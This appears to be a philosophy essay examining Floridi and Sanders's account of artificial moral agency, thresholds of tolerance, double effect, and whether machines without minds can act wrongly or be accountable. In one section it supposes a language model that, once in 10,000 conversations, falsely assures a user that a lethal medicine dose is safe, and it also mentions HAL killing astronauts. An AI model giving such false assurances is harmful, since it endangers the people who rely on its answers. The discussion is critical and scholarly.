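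The best illustration compares a virus, which deletes data that somebody needs, with a clean-up program, or "garbage collector", which deletes data that no program can reach any more. Both free up storage, and Floridi and Sanders say that which of them has done something bad depends on judgement and context. Suppose a disk holds 100 useful files and three unreachable ones. Let λ be the number of useful files lost plus the number of unreachable files still taking up space, so that λ starts at 3. If the virus deletes five useful files, λ rises to 8 and the action is evil. If the clean-up program removes the three unreachable files, λ falls to 0, and the action is good provided the program never removes anything useful. Ranking states only by how many files remained would make both programs evil, while ranking them only by free space would make both good.

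For viruses in general, Floridi and Sanders use a level function, λ, that counts the bits that differ between the computer's current state and the state it ought to be in. If a stretch of memory ought to read 1011 and a virus changes it to 1001, λ rises from 0 to 1. A dormant virus also raises λ, since it should not be there. But the count is a poor guide to severity because, as they admit, even one wrong bit in certain parts of a computer could have unpredictable consequences, while hundreds in a holiday photograph might go unnoticed.

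*Good* (2017), a conference paper on Floridi's ethics, objects that judging good and evil merely by the amount of entropy is simplistic. The objection would be strong if entropy here meant disorder, but an earlier example from Floridi and Sanders rules out that reading. In 1999 they imagined a virus that spreads an encoded picture of the Mona Lisa across the world's computers. Any one computer might hold part of her left eyebrow as an unrecognisable string of digits. Each machine becomes more disordered, but together they contain a new structure. Floridi and Sanders would expect us to think the technique beneficial if people used it to ask extraterrestrials for help in a global disaster, but they would call it evil if somebody used it for fun. They conclude that ordinary judgement has to come before any formal definition of evil.

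The same event can be good on one ranking and evil on another. Floridi and Sanders describe a child who throws a stone through the windscreen of a car at a rubbish tip. The child has made things worse if we rank states by the windscreen's value as an object, but better if we rank them by its capacity to become something else, because breaking it helps with the recycling.

Once people agree on a ranking, the verdict depends on a proof or counterexample, which may still be hard to find. Floridi and Sanders point out that no program could answer all such questions, because some amount to asking whether a given program will ever stop running, which no program can determine in every case. They also note that two interacting components with *p* and *q* states have *pq* states together, so two components with 1,000 states each have a million. A language model accepts vastly more inputs than anyone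 could check one by one. Testers may find one damaging reply fairly quickly, but they have little hope of proving that there are none.

### H, W and the morally qualifiable action

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* turns from actions to the agents that perform them, and holds that any agent capable of causing moral good or evil is a moral agent. In the case of the hospital under video surveillance, Floridi and Sanders count H, the human, and W, the machine, as agents from the start. They ask whether the two are moral agents only after H has killed the patient and W has cured her.

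By their own principle, anything capable of killing a patient is already a moral agent, so they did not need to wait for a death, which only makes the capacity obvious. "Moral evil" also cannot mean here what it meant in 2001, when only a responsible natural agent could produce it. In that sense, whichever of H and W is the machine could not have caused any.

The principle settles which agents are open to moral assessment, but not how to assess them. Floridi and Sanders say that it leaves open whether the verdict should depend on outcomes or intentions. In the hospital case, the reader supplies the verdict when told that one agent "kills" and the other "cures". But killing is not always unnecessary damage. If H had switched off a ventilator because the patient had refused further treatment, or because another patient with a better chance needed it, the video might look the same.

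To tell these cases apart, an observer would have to record what the patient wanted and what else H could have done. Neither is a fact about H's mind, so Floridi and Sanders can include both. A mind-independent account can therefore distinguish necessary from unnecessary damage in many cases, but it requires much more information than a security camera records.

### Thresholds and tolerances

The 2004 paper supplies the missing assessment with a threshold function. This takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level of abstraction and returns a single value. People agree in advance on a limit, the tolerance. If *f* is the threshold function, *o*₁ to *o*ₙ are the observables and *t* is the tolerance, the agent is morally good as long as

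*f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *t*

at all times. It is morally evil if some action takes the value above *t*. For software, Floridi and Sanders expect the function to be a mathematical formula, but human beings still have to choose the tolerance by ethical judgement. They think that for human agents we can usually state thresholds only partly in numbers, and that these rest on various forms of consensus. Companies are an intermediate case. We expect them to offer equal opportunities and to deal honestly with other firms, but so far nobody has reduced this to a formula.

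One of their examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors the patients as well as the temperature. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. Suppose well-being is scored out of ten for warmth and for sleep, and a patient who should have 8 on both has 5 for warmth and 4 for sleep. The shortfalls are 3 and 4, so the straight-line distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The thermostat is morally good if the tolerance is 6 but not if it is 4. Choosing this formula also means deciding that a point of sleep matters exactly as much as a point of warmth.

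### Twelve errors in a thousand emails

Floridi and Sanders apply both the threshold and their earlier test to an email filter, which shows most clearly how the two differ. In 1999 they counted a filter as faulty, and so evil, if it blocked a message it should have let through or let through one it should have blocked. The level function is the number of messages the filter has handled wrongly. Every mistake raises it, so one mistake is enough for the filter to count as evil.

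By 2004 they regarded this as unrealistic for a filter that keeps learning its user's preferences. They suggested that such a filter would be morally good if it wrongly filtered no more than a fixed percentage of incoming mail. A filter that gets 12 out of 1,000 messages wrong, for example, has an error rate of 1.2 per cent.

| Test | Errors allowed in 1,000 | Verdict on 12 errors |
|---|---|---|
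| Ranking of states (1999) | 0 | The action is evil |
| Tolerance of 1 per cent (2004) | 10 | The agent is evil |
| Tolerance of 2 per cent (2004) | 20 | The agent is good |

The verdicts of 1999 and 2004 do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about an action and the other about an agent, but they would give a user very different impressions of the filter. Between the second row and the third, the filter and its mistakes stay the same, and the only change is that someone has chosen a more generous limit.

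Applying a percentage also requires decisions that are easy to overlook, such as which messages to count. If we count from the first message and the error rate must stay within a tolerance of 2 per cent at all times, any mistake among the first 49 messages would make the filter evil, because one in 49 is slightly more than 2 per cent. We can avoid this by allowing a learning period or by counting only the latest 1,000 messages, but then someone has to decide how long the learning period should be or how many messages to count.

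A percentage also makes it hard to say which action was evil. In a batch of 1,000 with a tolerance of 1 per cent, the filter can make ten mistakes, and the eleventh takes it over the limit. But the eleventh may have let through an advertisement for shoes, while the third may have hidden a letter about a cancer test. If we want to know what the filter did wrong, hiding the letter is surely the better answer.

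We could give some errors more weight. Suppose nine of the 12 mistakes let junk through and three hid messages the user wanted. If we count each hidden message as five errors, the total is 9 + 15 = 24, or 2.4 per cent, and the filter fails even the more generous test. Floridi and Sanders can accept this, since they let the threshold be any function of the observables. But we cannot learn from the filter's behaviour that a hidden message is five times as bad as an unwanted advertisement.

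An observer cannot tell from the filter's behaviour alone which messages it has handled wrongly. The 1999 calculation relies on a condition called *pass*, which is true of a message if it should reach the user. A list of the messages received and delivered does not show this, because one person's junk may be mail that another person values. Floridi and Sanders accept that people typically define level functions with concepts that they can perceive only from outside the system. At the 2004 paper's levels of abstraction, the observer would have to add an observable for what the user wants, perhaps based on the user's corrections. Mindless morality therefore often has to take account of the patient's preferences, even though it leaves out the agent's mind.

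### One grave falsehood in ten thousand conversations

A tolerance suits errors that waste a few seconds of a user's time, but it is much less attractive for rare, serious acts. Suppose that once in 10,000 conversations a language model assures someone that a lethal dose of a medicine is safe, a statement we would call a grave lie if it came from a person who knew better. That rate, 0.01 per cent, is within a tolerance of 1 per cent or even 0.1 per cent, so the model would count as a morally good agent. Yet a bank clerk who robs one customer in 10,000 has still robbed someone, and treating the other 9,999 honestly does not excuse the robbery.

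The earlier test handles this case better. The false assurance took the user from a safe state to a much worse one, so the action was evil however many other conversations went well. But when we compare models, this test has the opposite problem of classifying too many as evil. A program that picks its words at random according to their probabilities may have some chance, however small, of producing almost any damaging sentence. If one possible bad outcome is enough to make a model evil, a model that gives lethal advice once in ten million conversations belongs in the same category as one that gives it every day.

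It seems best to use each test for a different purpose. Whether a particular reply was wrong depends on what it did to the person who received it, however good the system's record is elsewhere. An error rate is more useful for deciding whether a system is reliable enough to use. Someone who prefers a threshold for both purposes could have the function return the worst damage in any single conversation, instead of an average, and set a very low tolerance. This would catch the lethal advice, but the definition of a threshold function does not require it.

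At the other extreme, a threshold can make trivial failures unethical. Floridi and Sanders suppose that a computer game uses something like Menace, the noughts-and-crosses machine, as the player's opponent. They count the program as unethical if it still loses after playing enough games to learn from, because players would win too easily and the product might fail in the market. They let *T*(*M*) be the number of games a system starting in state *M* needs before it never loses again, and count the system as ethical if *T*(*M*) is within a set limit and unethical otherwise.

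They admit that the example is contrived, but it shows a difference from their earlier account. Losing at noughts and crosses does not damage anyone severely, so it could not be evil under the 2001 definition. The 2004 test drops severity and keeps only a limit that somebody considers important. By that standard, almost any program that disappoints its users could be unethical. Ordinary people distinguish a machine that works badly from one that breaks a moral norm, and a threshold preserves this distinction only if the function measures something morally important.

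### Whether the formalism explains anything

People supply both the ranking and the tolerance, so the formalism may only show that an act broke a human standard, without explaining why the act is wrong. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge this reliance on human judgement. They describe a method in which subjective judgements and common-sense values go into the ranking, and rigorous reasoning then determines how an action affects it.

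Floridi and Sanders also suggest how this might work in court. The plaintiff and the defendant could first agree on an entropy structure, with the judge arbitrating if necessary. The plaintiff would then try to find an instance in which the action made things worse, and the defendant would try to prove that there was none. Agreeing on the structure first could be useful because it would stop either side from changing its standard halfway through. But almost all the moral disagreement would take place in that first stage, where the method offers no guidance. In Moffatt's case, the two sides might have argued over whether a customer who could have found the right rule on another page was worse off because of the chatbot.

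A speed limit works in much the same way. A speed gun can establish that a driver doing 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone broke the limit, but the reason not to drive that fast past a school is the danger to the children. Someone who had set the limit at 30 just to collect fines could use the same speed gun and get the same reading. Likewise, the user's missed cancer appointment, rather than the error rate of 1.2 per cent, explains why the filter's conduct was bad.

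So any explanation has to come from the account of damage. Floridi and Sanders offer four general laws from Floridi's earlier work, under which entropy ought not to be caused, ought to be prevented and ought to be removed, and information welfare ought to be promoted by increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information. But if "entropy" only means a lower place in a ranking people have already chosen, the first law is little more than an instruction not to make things worse. Floridi and Sanders themselves warn that the notion may become circular without a prior view of what is good and bad.

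Floridi argues that everything that exists has some minimal intrinsic value. On that view, a virus that deletes a student's thesis has wronged the file as well as the student. Brey (2008) finds no convincing argument for this and would say instead that many inanimate things deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to persons, whether practical or emotional. *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology* also rejects the idea that value is a basic category of what exists.

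Brey's version is more plausible, and it is enough for most of the relevant cases. The deletion was bad because the student lost months of work, and the false assurance about the medicine was bad because it put someone's life in danger. These judgments don't require deciding whether files matter in themselves, or whether the virus or the model has a mind. The account of damage can therefore explain why an outcome is bad, which a threshold by itself cannot. Claiming that the machine acted wrongly in causing it is a further step.

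### Theories of evil that require more than damage

According to Floridi and Sanders, S. L. Anderson argued in 1990 that an evil action must be conscious, voluntary and wilful, and must harm at least one other person or allow such harm. A machine without mental states could not meet these conditions. Floridi and Sanders answer that Anderson defined only moral evil, and that we need a less demanding definition that covers all kinds of evil, since people also speak of the evil of earthquakes and plagues.

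This is a reasonable argument about the word "evil", but it does little to show that machines can act wrongly. People who call an earthquake an evil mean that it is a terrible thing to happen, not that the earthquake did something it ought not to have done. If artificial evil is like natural evil in this way, a machine's lethal advice would be a terrible event and not a wrong act. Floridi and Sanders need a reason to put the machine closer to the arsonist than to the flood, and the severity of the damage cannot be that reason, since a flood may do just as much.

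John Kekes presents a different challenge, because he agrees with much of their account. He too holds that "evil" applies primarily to actions, and that an action is evil if it causes serious and morally unjustified harm. But he also thinks that evil actions always reflect badly on their agents, who are responsible for them. For Kekes, an action is autonomous only if the agent chooses it without being forced, understands its significance, and prefers it after comparing it with the alternatives. Many people who do terrible things fail at least one of these conditions, so their actions are not autonomous, but Kekes still holds them responsible. He denies that they are excused by the principle "ought implies can", according to which nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do.

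Floridi and Sanders think this gives up too much. They say that Kekes has described freedom rather than autonomy, and that an agent is autonomous if it regulates itself. They keep "ought implies can" and drop the claim that every evil action reflects badly on its agent. They argue that "evil" primarily describes actions, so we can call an action evil and ask separately whether anyone is responsible for it. In their view, an agent is evil only in a derivative sense, when it regularly performs evil actions. Animals and artificial agents can be evil in this sense even though they do not understand what they do.

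This is a good answer to Kekes. We can judge what the ticket clerk with the faulty fare sheet told the customer without deciding whether to blame the clerk, and people commonly make such judgements. It also gives a more sensible view of agents than the 2004 paper. On the earlier view, an agent is evil only if it shows a pattern of evil actions, whereas in the 2004 paper a single action that crosses the threshold is enough. But the clerk has a mind, and intended to tell the customer the fare rule. Judging an action separately from its agent does not show that an action can be wrong when the agent intended nothing at all.

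Floridi and Sanders themselves noticed that damage might not be enough. In the 1999 paper they call their treatment of the broken windscreen "absurdly naïve", partly because it ignores the child's intent, and they accept that we would judge an accidental breakage differently from a deliberate one. The damage is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Intent may affect only how much we should blame the child, or it may affect whether the child did anything wrong.

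## Whether an act can be wrong whatever its agent has in mind

Moral philosophers have long argued about whether intention affects what a person is morally permitted to do, mostly using examples from war and medicine. If intent affects only blame, a child who breaks a windscreen by accident does wrong as much as one who breaks it on purpose, but has an excuse. It would then be easier to claim that a machine can do wrong even if it intends nothing.

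### The pilot and the poisoner

Much of the argument concerns the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's defence of killing in self-defence. It holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but may not cause the same harm as a means to that good. In the usual example, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians nearby. According to the doctrine, only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

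Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, calls it "a very odd idea" that a person's intentions help determine what that person may do. She imagines a pilot with orders to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, who asks us whether he may. If intentions do matter in this way, we should reply that it depends on which of the two he would be aiming to destroy. The pilot would then have to examine his own intentions to find out whether he may drop the bombs, and Thomson doubts that anyone can really think this.

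Her other example is Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks it is clearly permissible for him to give it to her, because she needs it to live. He would be gravely at fault, since he means to kill her, but this does not make the act impermissible.

Thomson concludes that neither a person's intention nor their fault is relevant to whether an act is permissible. Alfred is at fault even though his act was permissible, and someone who acts wrongly with a complete excuse is not at fault. She suspects that people resist this conclusion because they see morality as a set of instructions for being a good person, and so assume that only bad people can violate it.

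*Moral Dimensions* (Scanlon 2008) also separates permissibility from the agent's reasons. According to *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer 2010), Scanlon thinks the doctrine of double effect appeals to us because we confuse whether an agent may do something with whether the agent decided well. Whether the agent may do it depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. If I break a promise for selfish reasons, the act is normally wrong because I promised, and my selfishness is a fault in how I decided.

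For Scanlon, the "meaning" of an act is the significance of the agent's willingness to do it for a particular reason. It is permissible for a mafioso to pay for his dinner only to show off, but the meaning of his act is that he has no respect for his host. Blame depends on meaning because, for Scanlon, to blame people is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to them accordingly.

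Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes affect permissibility indirectly. For example, when someone pretends to care about a rich relative's health in order to inherit, the motive matters, but only because of a more basic requirement not to mislead people or exploit their mistakes.

### What defenders of double effect reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, plausible versions of the doctrine are meant for people who already have a good aim and want to know how they may pursue it. They must also keep the harm in proportion and look for less harmful alternatives. So although Thomson's example of the pilot makes the doctrine look like a request for introspection, a defender could tell the pilot to attack the factory if enough depends on it, to spare the children as far as he can, and not to make their deaths part of his plan.

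This is sensible advice, and the two plans would lead to different conduct if circumstances changed. If the hospital moved its patients out the day before, a pilot who wanted to destroy the factory would still have a reason to fly, while one who wanted to kill the children would look for another target. But in Thomson's case the same bombs fall on the same town whichever plan the pilot has. The defender still has to say that one raid is permissible and the other is not, and the advice does not explain why.

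Our judgements about intention may also depend on our moral judgements more than the doctrine allows. Research by Joshua Knobe, described in the encyclopedia, found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. If we call a death intended partly because we already think the act was wrong, the intention cannot explain why it was wrong.

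Lillehammer has a better counterexample, although he does not set out to defend double effect. Suppose I tell your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in the preliminary round. It is true, and your friends would have found out eventually, but I say it only to humiliate you. Lillehammer argues that my intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and that anyone who understands it as humiliation needs no further explanation of why it is wrong. Scanlon might answer that the act makes you worse off. But you might be so used to my bullying that you no longer care, and still think I had wronged you.

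Some acts are probably wrong because of the intention behind them. Many others are wrong for other reasons, such as giving a patient the wrong medicine or telling a customer the wrong fare rule. An account of wrongdoing that ignores intentions can cover these acts, as long as it does not claim to cover every wrong.

### Jackson's three drugs

Even apart from intentions, whether an act is wrong might depend on what the agent believed. The ticket clerk who read out a mistaken fare rule had every reason to think it correct. Whether the clerk ought to have read it out depends on what "ought" means, and an example from Frank Jackson shows how far the word's two main senses can differ.

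Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism about Rightness* repeats a version of the case in which a doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which. To keep the sums simple, we can assume that A is certain to give a partial cure and that B and C are equally likely to be the complete one. We can score a complete cure as 10, a partial cure as 8 and death as −1,000.

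| Jill gives | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| Drug C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Drugs B and C each have an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1,000) = −495. Drug A has the highest expected value as long as death scores below 6.

Suppose B is in fact the cure. Jill ought to give John drug B in the objective sense of "ought", which depends on the facts, but drug A in the subjective sense, which depends on her point of view. She knows that A is not what she objectively ought to give, because one of the other two drugs must be better, but she would be reckless to give him either of those. Philosophers disagree about which sense is more important. Mason notes that H. A. Prichard convinced W. D. Ross to change his mind in favour of the subjective sense.

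The objective sense of "ought" suits a mind-independent account best, because it does not refer to anyone's beliefs. Objectively, the clerk ought not to have given the customer that rule, and if a chatbot's conduct can be wrong at all, the same applies to Air Canada's chatbot. Some philosophers tie the subjective "ought" to the evidence available to the agent instead of the agent's actual beliefs. Only the version based on actual beliefs requires a mind, so the evidence version might fit a machine too. The correct rule was on another page of the airline's website, and we could ask whether the chatbot had access to it.

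But calling an act objectively wrong is not much of a criticism. If B is the cure, Jill acts wrongly in this sense by giving John drug A, although any sensible colleague would have done the same. A medical program that recommended A would also be objectively wrong, even though nobody should want it to recommend anything else.

### Pianos, cats and choosers

Even if Thomson and Scanlon are right, it doesn't follow that something with no intentions can act wrongly. A chess player's reasons for moving a bishop make no difference to whether the move is legal. But if a cat knocks the bishop one square along a diagonal, the cat has made neither a legal move nor an illegal one, because it isn't playing. Similarly, Thomson argues that it doesn't matter which intention Alfred has, but it might still matter whether he can have intentions at all.

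Thomson thinks that things without minds can kill. If a piano falls off a roof onto a man and he dies, she says, the piano killed him, although pianos commit no acts of aggression. But it would be strange to say that the piano had a duty not to fall.

According to Lillehammer, Scanlon holds that intentions do not affect whether an act is permissible because he thinks that permissibility applies only to alternatives an agent can choose between, and that we cannot choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer doubts that permissibility is limited in this way. He suggests that the limit would make sense if every wrong act deserved blame, but Scanlon denies that. Anyone who does accept the limit, however, must conclude that a machine incapable of choice cannot do anything impermissible. Scanlon's reason for ignoring intentions is therefore also a reason not to extend his conclusion to such machines.

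A chess program can make an illegal move whether or not it has a mind, so some standards clearly apply to machines. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, grants that we say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, but argues that we mean only that it is not performing its function. This judgement is normative but not moral. The Air Canada chatbot gave a wrong answer in this sense, much as a broken thermometer gives a wrong temperature.

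### Who can have a duty

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that to have a moral duty is to be something whose behaviour moral standards should guide, and which we should therefore judge by them. This suggests that only something able to follow a moral standard can have a duty. Unlike an arsonist, who could have followed the rule against burning down houses, an earthquake that destroys a town breaches no duty, because no standard could have led it to do otherwise.

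The requirement has to concern a general capacity to follow duties, because people cannot follow every duty on every occasion. Jill does not know which drug will cure John, so she cannot follow the instruction to give him that drug, but she is still the kind of being to whom doctors' duties apply.

Semler distinguishes what she calls deontic moral agents, whose actions can be right or wrong, from responsible moral agents. A deontic moral agent must be capable of intentional action and have moral concepts. A patch of ice that makes a pedestrian slip fails the first condition. A lion that kills a gazelle acts but fails the second condition because it has no notion of wrongness. A responsible moral agent must also understand and respond to moral reasons. Semler thinks a child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, even if the child is not yet accountable for it.

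Her distinction supports Floridi and Sanders's claim that an agent can do wrong without being responsible. But she thinks even a deontic moral agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions, which their account leaves out. Whether she is right depends on what an agent needs in order to be guided by a duty.

### Whether guidance needs feeling

Himma thinks moral agency requires consciousness. He says a moral agent must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. This knowledge involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, recognising which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma admits that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but argues that they all presuppose it because praise and censure make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame.

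This argument is more convincing about blame than about wrongness. Scolding a machine that cannot feel ashamed may be pointless, but the machine might still recognise a rule and follow it.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a reason that has more to do with guidance. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. If it is standing on someone's foot and she asks it to move because it is hurting her, the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain and so does not understand what is bad about pain. Véliz also says that a robot offering to carry someone's shopping is following an instruction and not acting for a reason.

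Véliz adds that a program without feelings can pursue only proxies for what matters morally. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, as a rough way of preventing suffering, but children may cry during vaccinations they should have. The programmer could add an exception, but she expects the program to go wrong again in the next unfamiliar case.

This shows that a crude rule is a poor guide, but it does not show that feeling is needed to correct it. A program with enough information about vaccination and disease could reach the right answer about the child. Véliz also accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, as long as they know what some pain is like. If we can understand an unfamiliar pain through a familiar one, it is less obvious that all moral understanding must rest on felt experience. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler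 argues that an agent can have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without felt experience.

Véliz wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons and can only program it differently, but people now regularly get a language model to change its answer by arguing with it. She could reply that the argument is just more input, but the difference between persuading and programming is no longer obvious to an observer.

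If Himma and Véliz are right, a machine without consciousness can do wrong only in the sense of malfunctioning or causing a bad outcome, and any moral wrong belongs to the people who made or used it. This is a serious problem for an account that leaves open whether machines have feelings, because we could not use it to tell whether a machine had acted wrongly.

### Responding to reasons without consciousness

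Other philosophers think that a duty can guide anything with the right organisation, whether or not it feels anything. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a moral agent must have intentional states, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. One argument is that people can competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which non-human beings are conscious. This gives the view some support but does not prove it, since moral agency could require consciousness even if consciousness is hard to check.

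Gudmunsen's view does not entirely avoid attributing mental states, since it holds that functional states of the right kind are intentional states and that many artificial systems already have them. Semler disagrees about existing systems, and Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also conclude that current AI lacks genuine agency, partly because it works within objectives that its makers set. Gudmunsen too thinks that no artificial system is yet a moral agent. Designed systems usually take their moral judgements from others, which in Gudmunsen's view means that they are not autonomous.

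*Meta-ethics and AI* comes closer to a mind-independent account. It asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, and proposes three capacities, which it defines by what they do and not by how they feel:

- moral reasoning, which includes working out which principles to follow as well as applying given ones
- moral intentionality, or aiming to do what is right according to principles the system has worked out for itself
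- moral reflection, or revising those principles on finding that they conflict

The paper illustrates the idea with board games. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive calculation and rules that people had supplied. AlphaGo, which learned to play Go, found strategies that professionals studied and adopted, so it became natural to say the program had some insight into the game. A system whose moral conduct was similarly original might deserve a similar description.

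*Meta-ethics and AI* offers the three capacities only as a working threshold for a particular inquiry and leaves open whether full moral agency or responsibility requires more. It acknowledges that the comparison with Go proves nothing about consciousness. It also says that current language models do not qualify, because they cannot derive for themselves the principles they should follow, and that merely following rules their developers imposed is not moral intentionality.

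This last requirement seems too strict a condition for having duties. Most people get their principles from parents and teachers, and someone who never questioned those principles could still act wrongly by breaking them. The requirement also makes the origin of a system's principles important, although the paper says that what a system can do matters, not how it does it. A system seems able to act wrongly if it can recognise moral considerations and change its conduct because of them.

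On this view, only a machine that has the capacity can do moral wrong, in both the objective and the evidence-based sense, whether or not anyone should blame it; any other machine can only malfunction. This requirement is much stricter than Floridi and Sanders's criteria for agency, and a spam filter that learns its user's preferences would not meet it.

### Animals that act for moral reasons

Mark Rowlands separates moral conduct from responsibility in a different way. *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (Rowlands 2012) defines a moral subject as a being that is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. He argues that some animals are moral subjects because they act on emotions with moral content, such as concern for another animal, even if they cannot state what makes that concern appropriate. In the IAI interview *Animal Morality*, he rejects holding animals responsible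 and calls the medieval practice of putting them on trial silly.

Critics doubt that this middle category is stable. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* argues that if animals do act for moral reasons, it is harder to explain why they are not responsible. The distinctions needed to excuse them may weaken the sense in which they act for reasons at all. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, thinks that Rowlands's moral subjects respond to moral reasons but do not act for them. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, defends a similar category on other grounds. She holds that animals unconsciously select among their motivations, which gives them some control over what they do. But they are not aware of their reasons as reasons, so they deserve neither praise nor blame.

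Schrynemakers's answer is plausible, and small children seem to be in a similar position. If it is right, an animal's act can be wrong without being blameworthy, and a mind-independent account requires wrongness to be separable from blame in this way. But Rowlands separates them by attributing emotions and motives to animals, so his approach does not extend to a machine that may have neither. His category also depends on why an animal acts, whereas Thomson and Scanlon argue that motives do not determine whether an act is wrong. A dog's concern for an injured child may be admirable without showing that the dog had a duty to help.

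### Guidance that an observer can record

None of Floridi and Sanders's three criteria corresponds to being guided by moral considerations. Adaptability can help a system conform better to a standard after a correction, but a system can be adaptable without such guidance. Menace changes how it plays noughts and crosses after a loss, and no moral consideration guides it. A system can also respond to reasons without learning. For example, a language model with frozen weights can give a different reply when a user mentions that someone's life is at risk.

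A mind-independent account could therefore replace adaptability with a test of responsiveness. Semler notes that philosophers often understand responsiveness in terms of what an agent would have done if the reasons had been different. Testers could ask a chatbot about a bereavement fare many times, sometimes adding that the customer will spend scarce savings based on the answer and sometimes that the customer is only curious. They could record whether the chatbot checks the rule more carefully, or expresses more doubt, when more is at stake.

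The test would need to rule out conduct that only looks moral. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys solely so that other children will play with him, and who would refuse to share if that got him more playtime. Testers could check a chatbot for this by making a harmful answer score better than a harmless one and seeing which it gives.

A chatbot that passed many such tests would meet a functional version of the capacity requirement, even if nobody knew whether it had beliefs or feelings. Its false answer about fares could then be morally wrong, not just faulty or expensive. Himma and Véliz would still disagree, since a moral zombie would pass them all.

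## Accountability without responsibility, and the objections to it

Even if a chatbot can act wrongly, hardly anyone thinks it deserves blame. Floridi and Sanders agree that praising or blaming an artificial agent would be ridiculous, but they also think machines can be moral agents. They reconcile these views by separating accountability from responsibility.

An agent is morally accountable for something if the agent is its source and it can be morally assessed. An action can be morally assessed if it can cause moral good or evil. To be morally responsible, the agent must also have the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders apply this distinction to HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If HAL meets their criteria for agency, it is accountable for the deaths but not responsible.

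The definition of accountability can be read as requiring an agent to be *the* source of something or only *a* source. Nobody can be responsible without being accountable, so if an airline's chatbot were the sole source of what it tells a customer, the airline could be neither accountable nor responsible for the answer. Floridi and Sanders accept that an organisation may be accountable for software that many people helped to produce, so "a source" is the better reading.

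### No goals, no intentions, no freedom

Floridi and Sanders consider four reasons for denying that the machine in their hospital example is a moral agent, one of which is that machines have no goals. They reply that an observer could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the level of abstraction, and that H and W would both show it, so readers still could not tell the human from the machine. They leave goals out because they also want to discuss groups and organisations, whose combined actions may do good or harm that no member aimed at. Their reply is reasonable, since a chess program pursues checkmate by any behavioural standard. Someone who insists that a real goal has to matter to whoever has it is objecting that the machine lacks feelings.

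Other critics say that a moral agent must intend or want to do what it does, and be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to such states, and that an agent counts as a moral agent if it plays "the moral game", whether or not it knows it is playing. In their view, its intentions matter only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, could regard human beings as moral agents even at a level of abstraction that left out all their goals, feelings and knowledge, because their actions would still increase or reduce welfare.

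But floods reduce welfare too, and consequentialists don't say that a flood ought to have done otherwise, because their standard compares the options open to someone who can choose. They can therefore ignore an agent's motives more easily than they can ignore whether it chooses at all. The cat that knocks a bishop along a diagonal affects the chess game without playing it, and a machine might affect the moral game in the same way.

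Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. They argue that H and W could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. *Responsible computers?* (Stahl, 2006) instead holds that hardware and software clearly determine what a computer does, even when nobody can predict it. The two descriptions can both be correct because they are at different levels of abstraction.

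Non-determinism is a poor substitute for freedom. A roulette wheel could have stopped at a different number, but it did not choose where to stop. The claim that H and W could have acted differently had they chosen differently is more useful, provided we can say what choosing involves. If it involves comparing options and acting on the result, a chess program chooses, unlike a roulette wheel. Many compatibilists could accept this account of choosing as a start, though Johnson would not.

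### The objection from responsibility

Floridi and Sanders think that only the last objection has real strength. According to this objection, something is a moral agent only if it could in principle stand trial for what it does. Machines could not, so they are merely causes. Floridi and Sanders point out that a trial may be inappropriate for two reasons. It may be unfair, because the accused lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense for that kind of thing, as it would for a thermostat. The objection is that trying a machine is inappropriate for the second reason.

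The critic thinks it is pointless to call something a moral agent if we can never hold it responsible. Floridi and Sanders reply that the critic wrongly assumes that all talk of what ought to happen must lead to a finding of responsibility. They call this a "juridical fallacy". They argue that we also correct, guide and prevent, and that to do so we have to know where good and evil come from, even when nobody deserves blame. They consider it unfair to accuse the critic of confusing finding the source of an evil with deciding whether the source deserves blame, since the critic may see the difference and still object.

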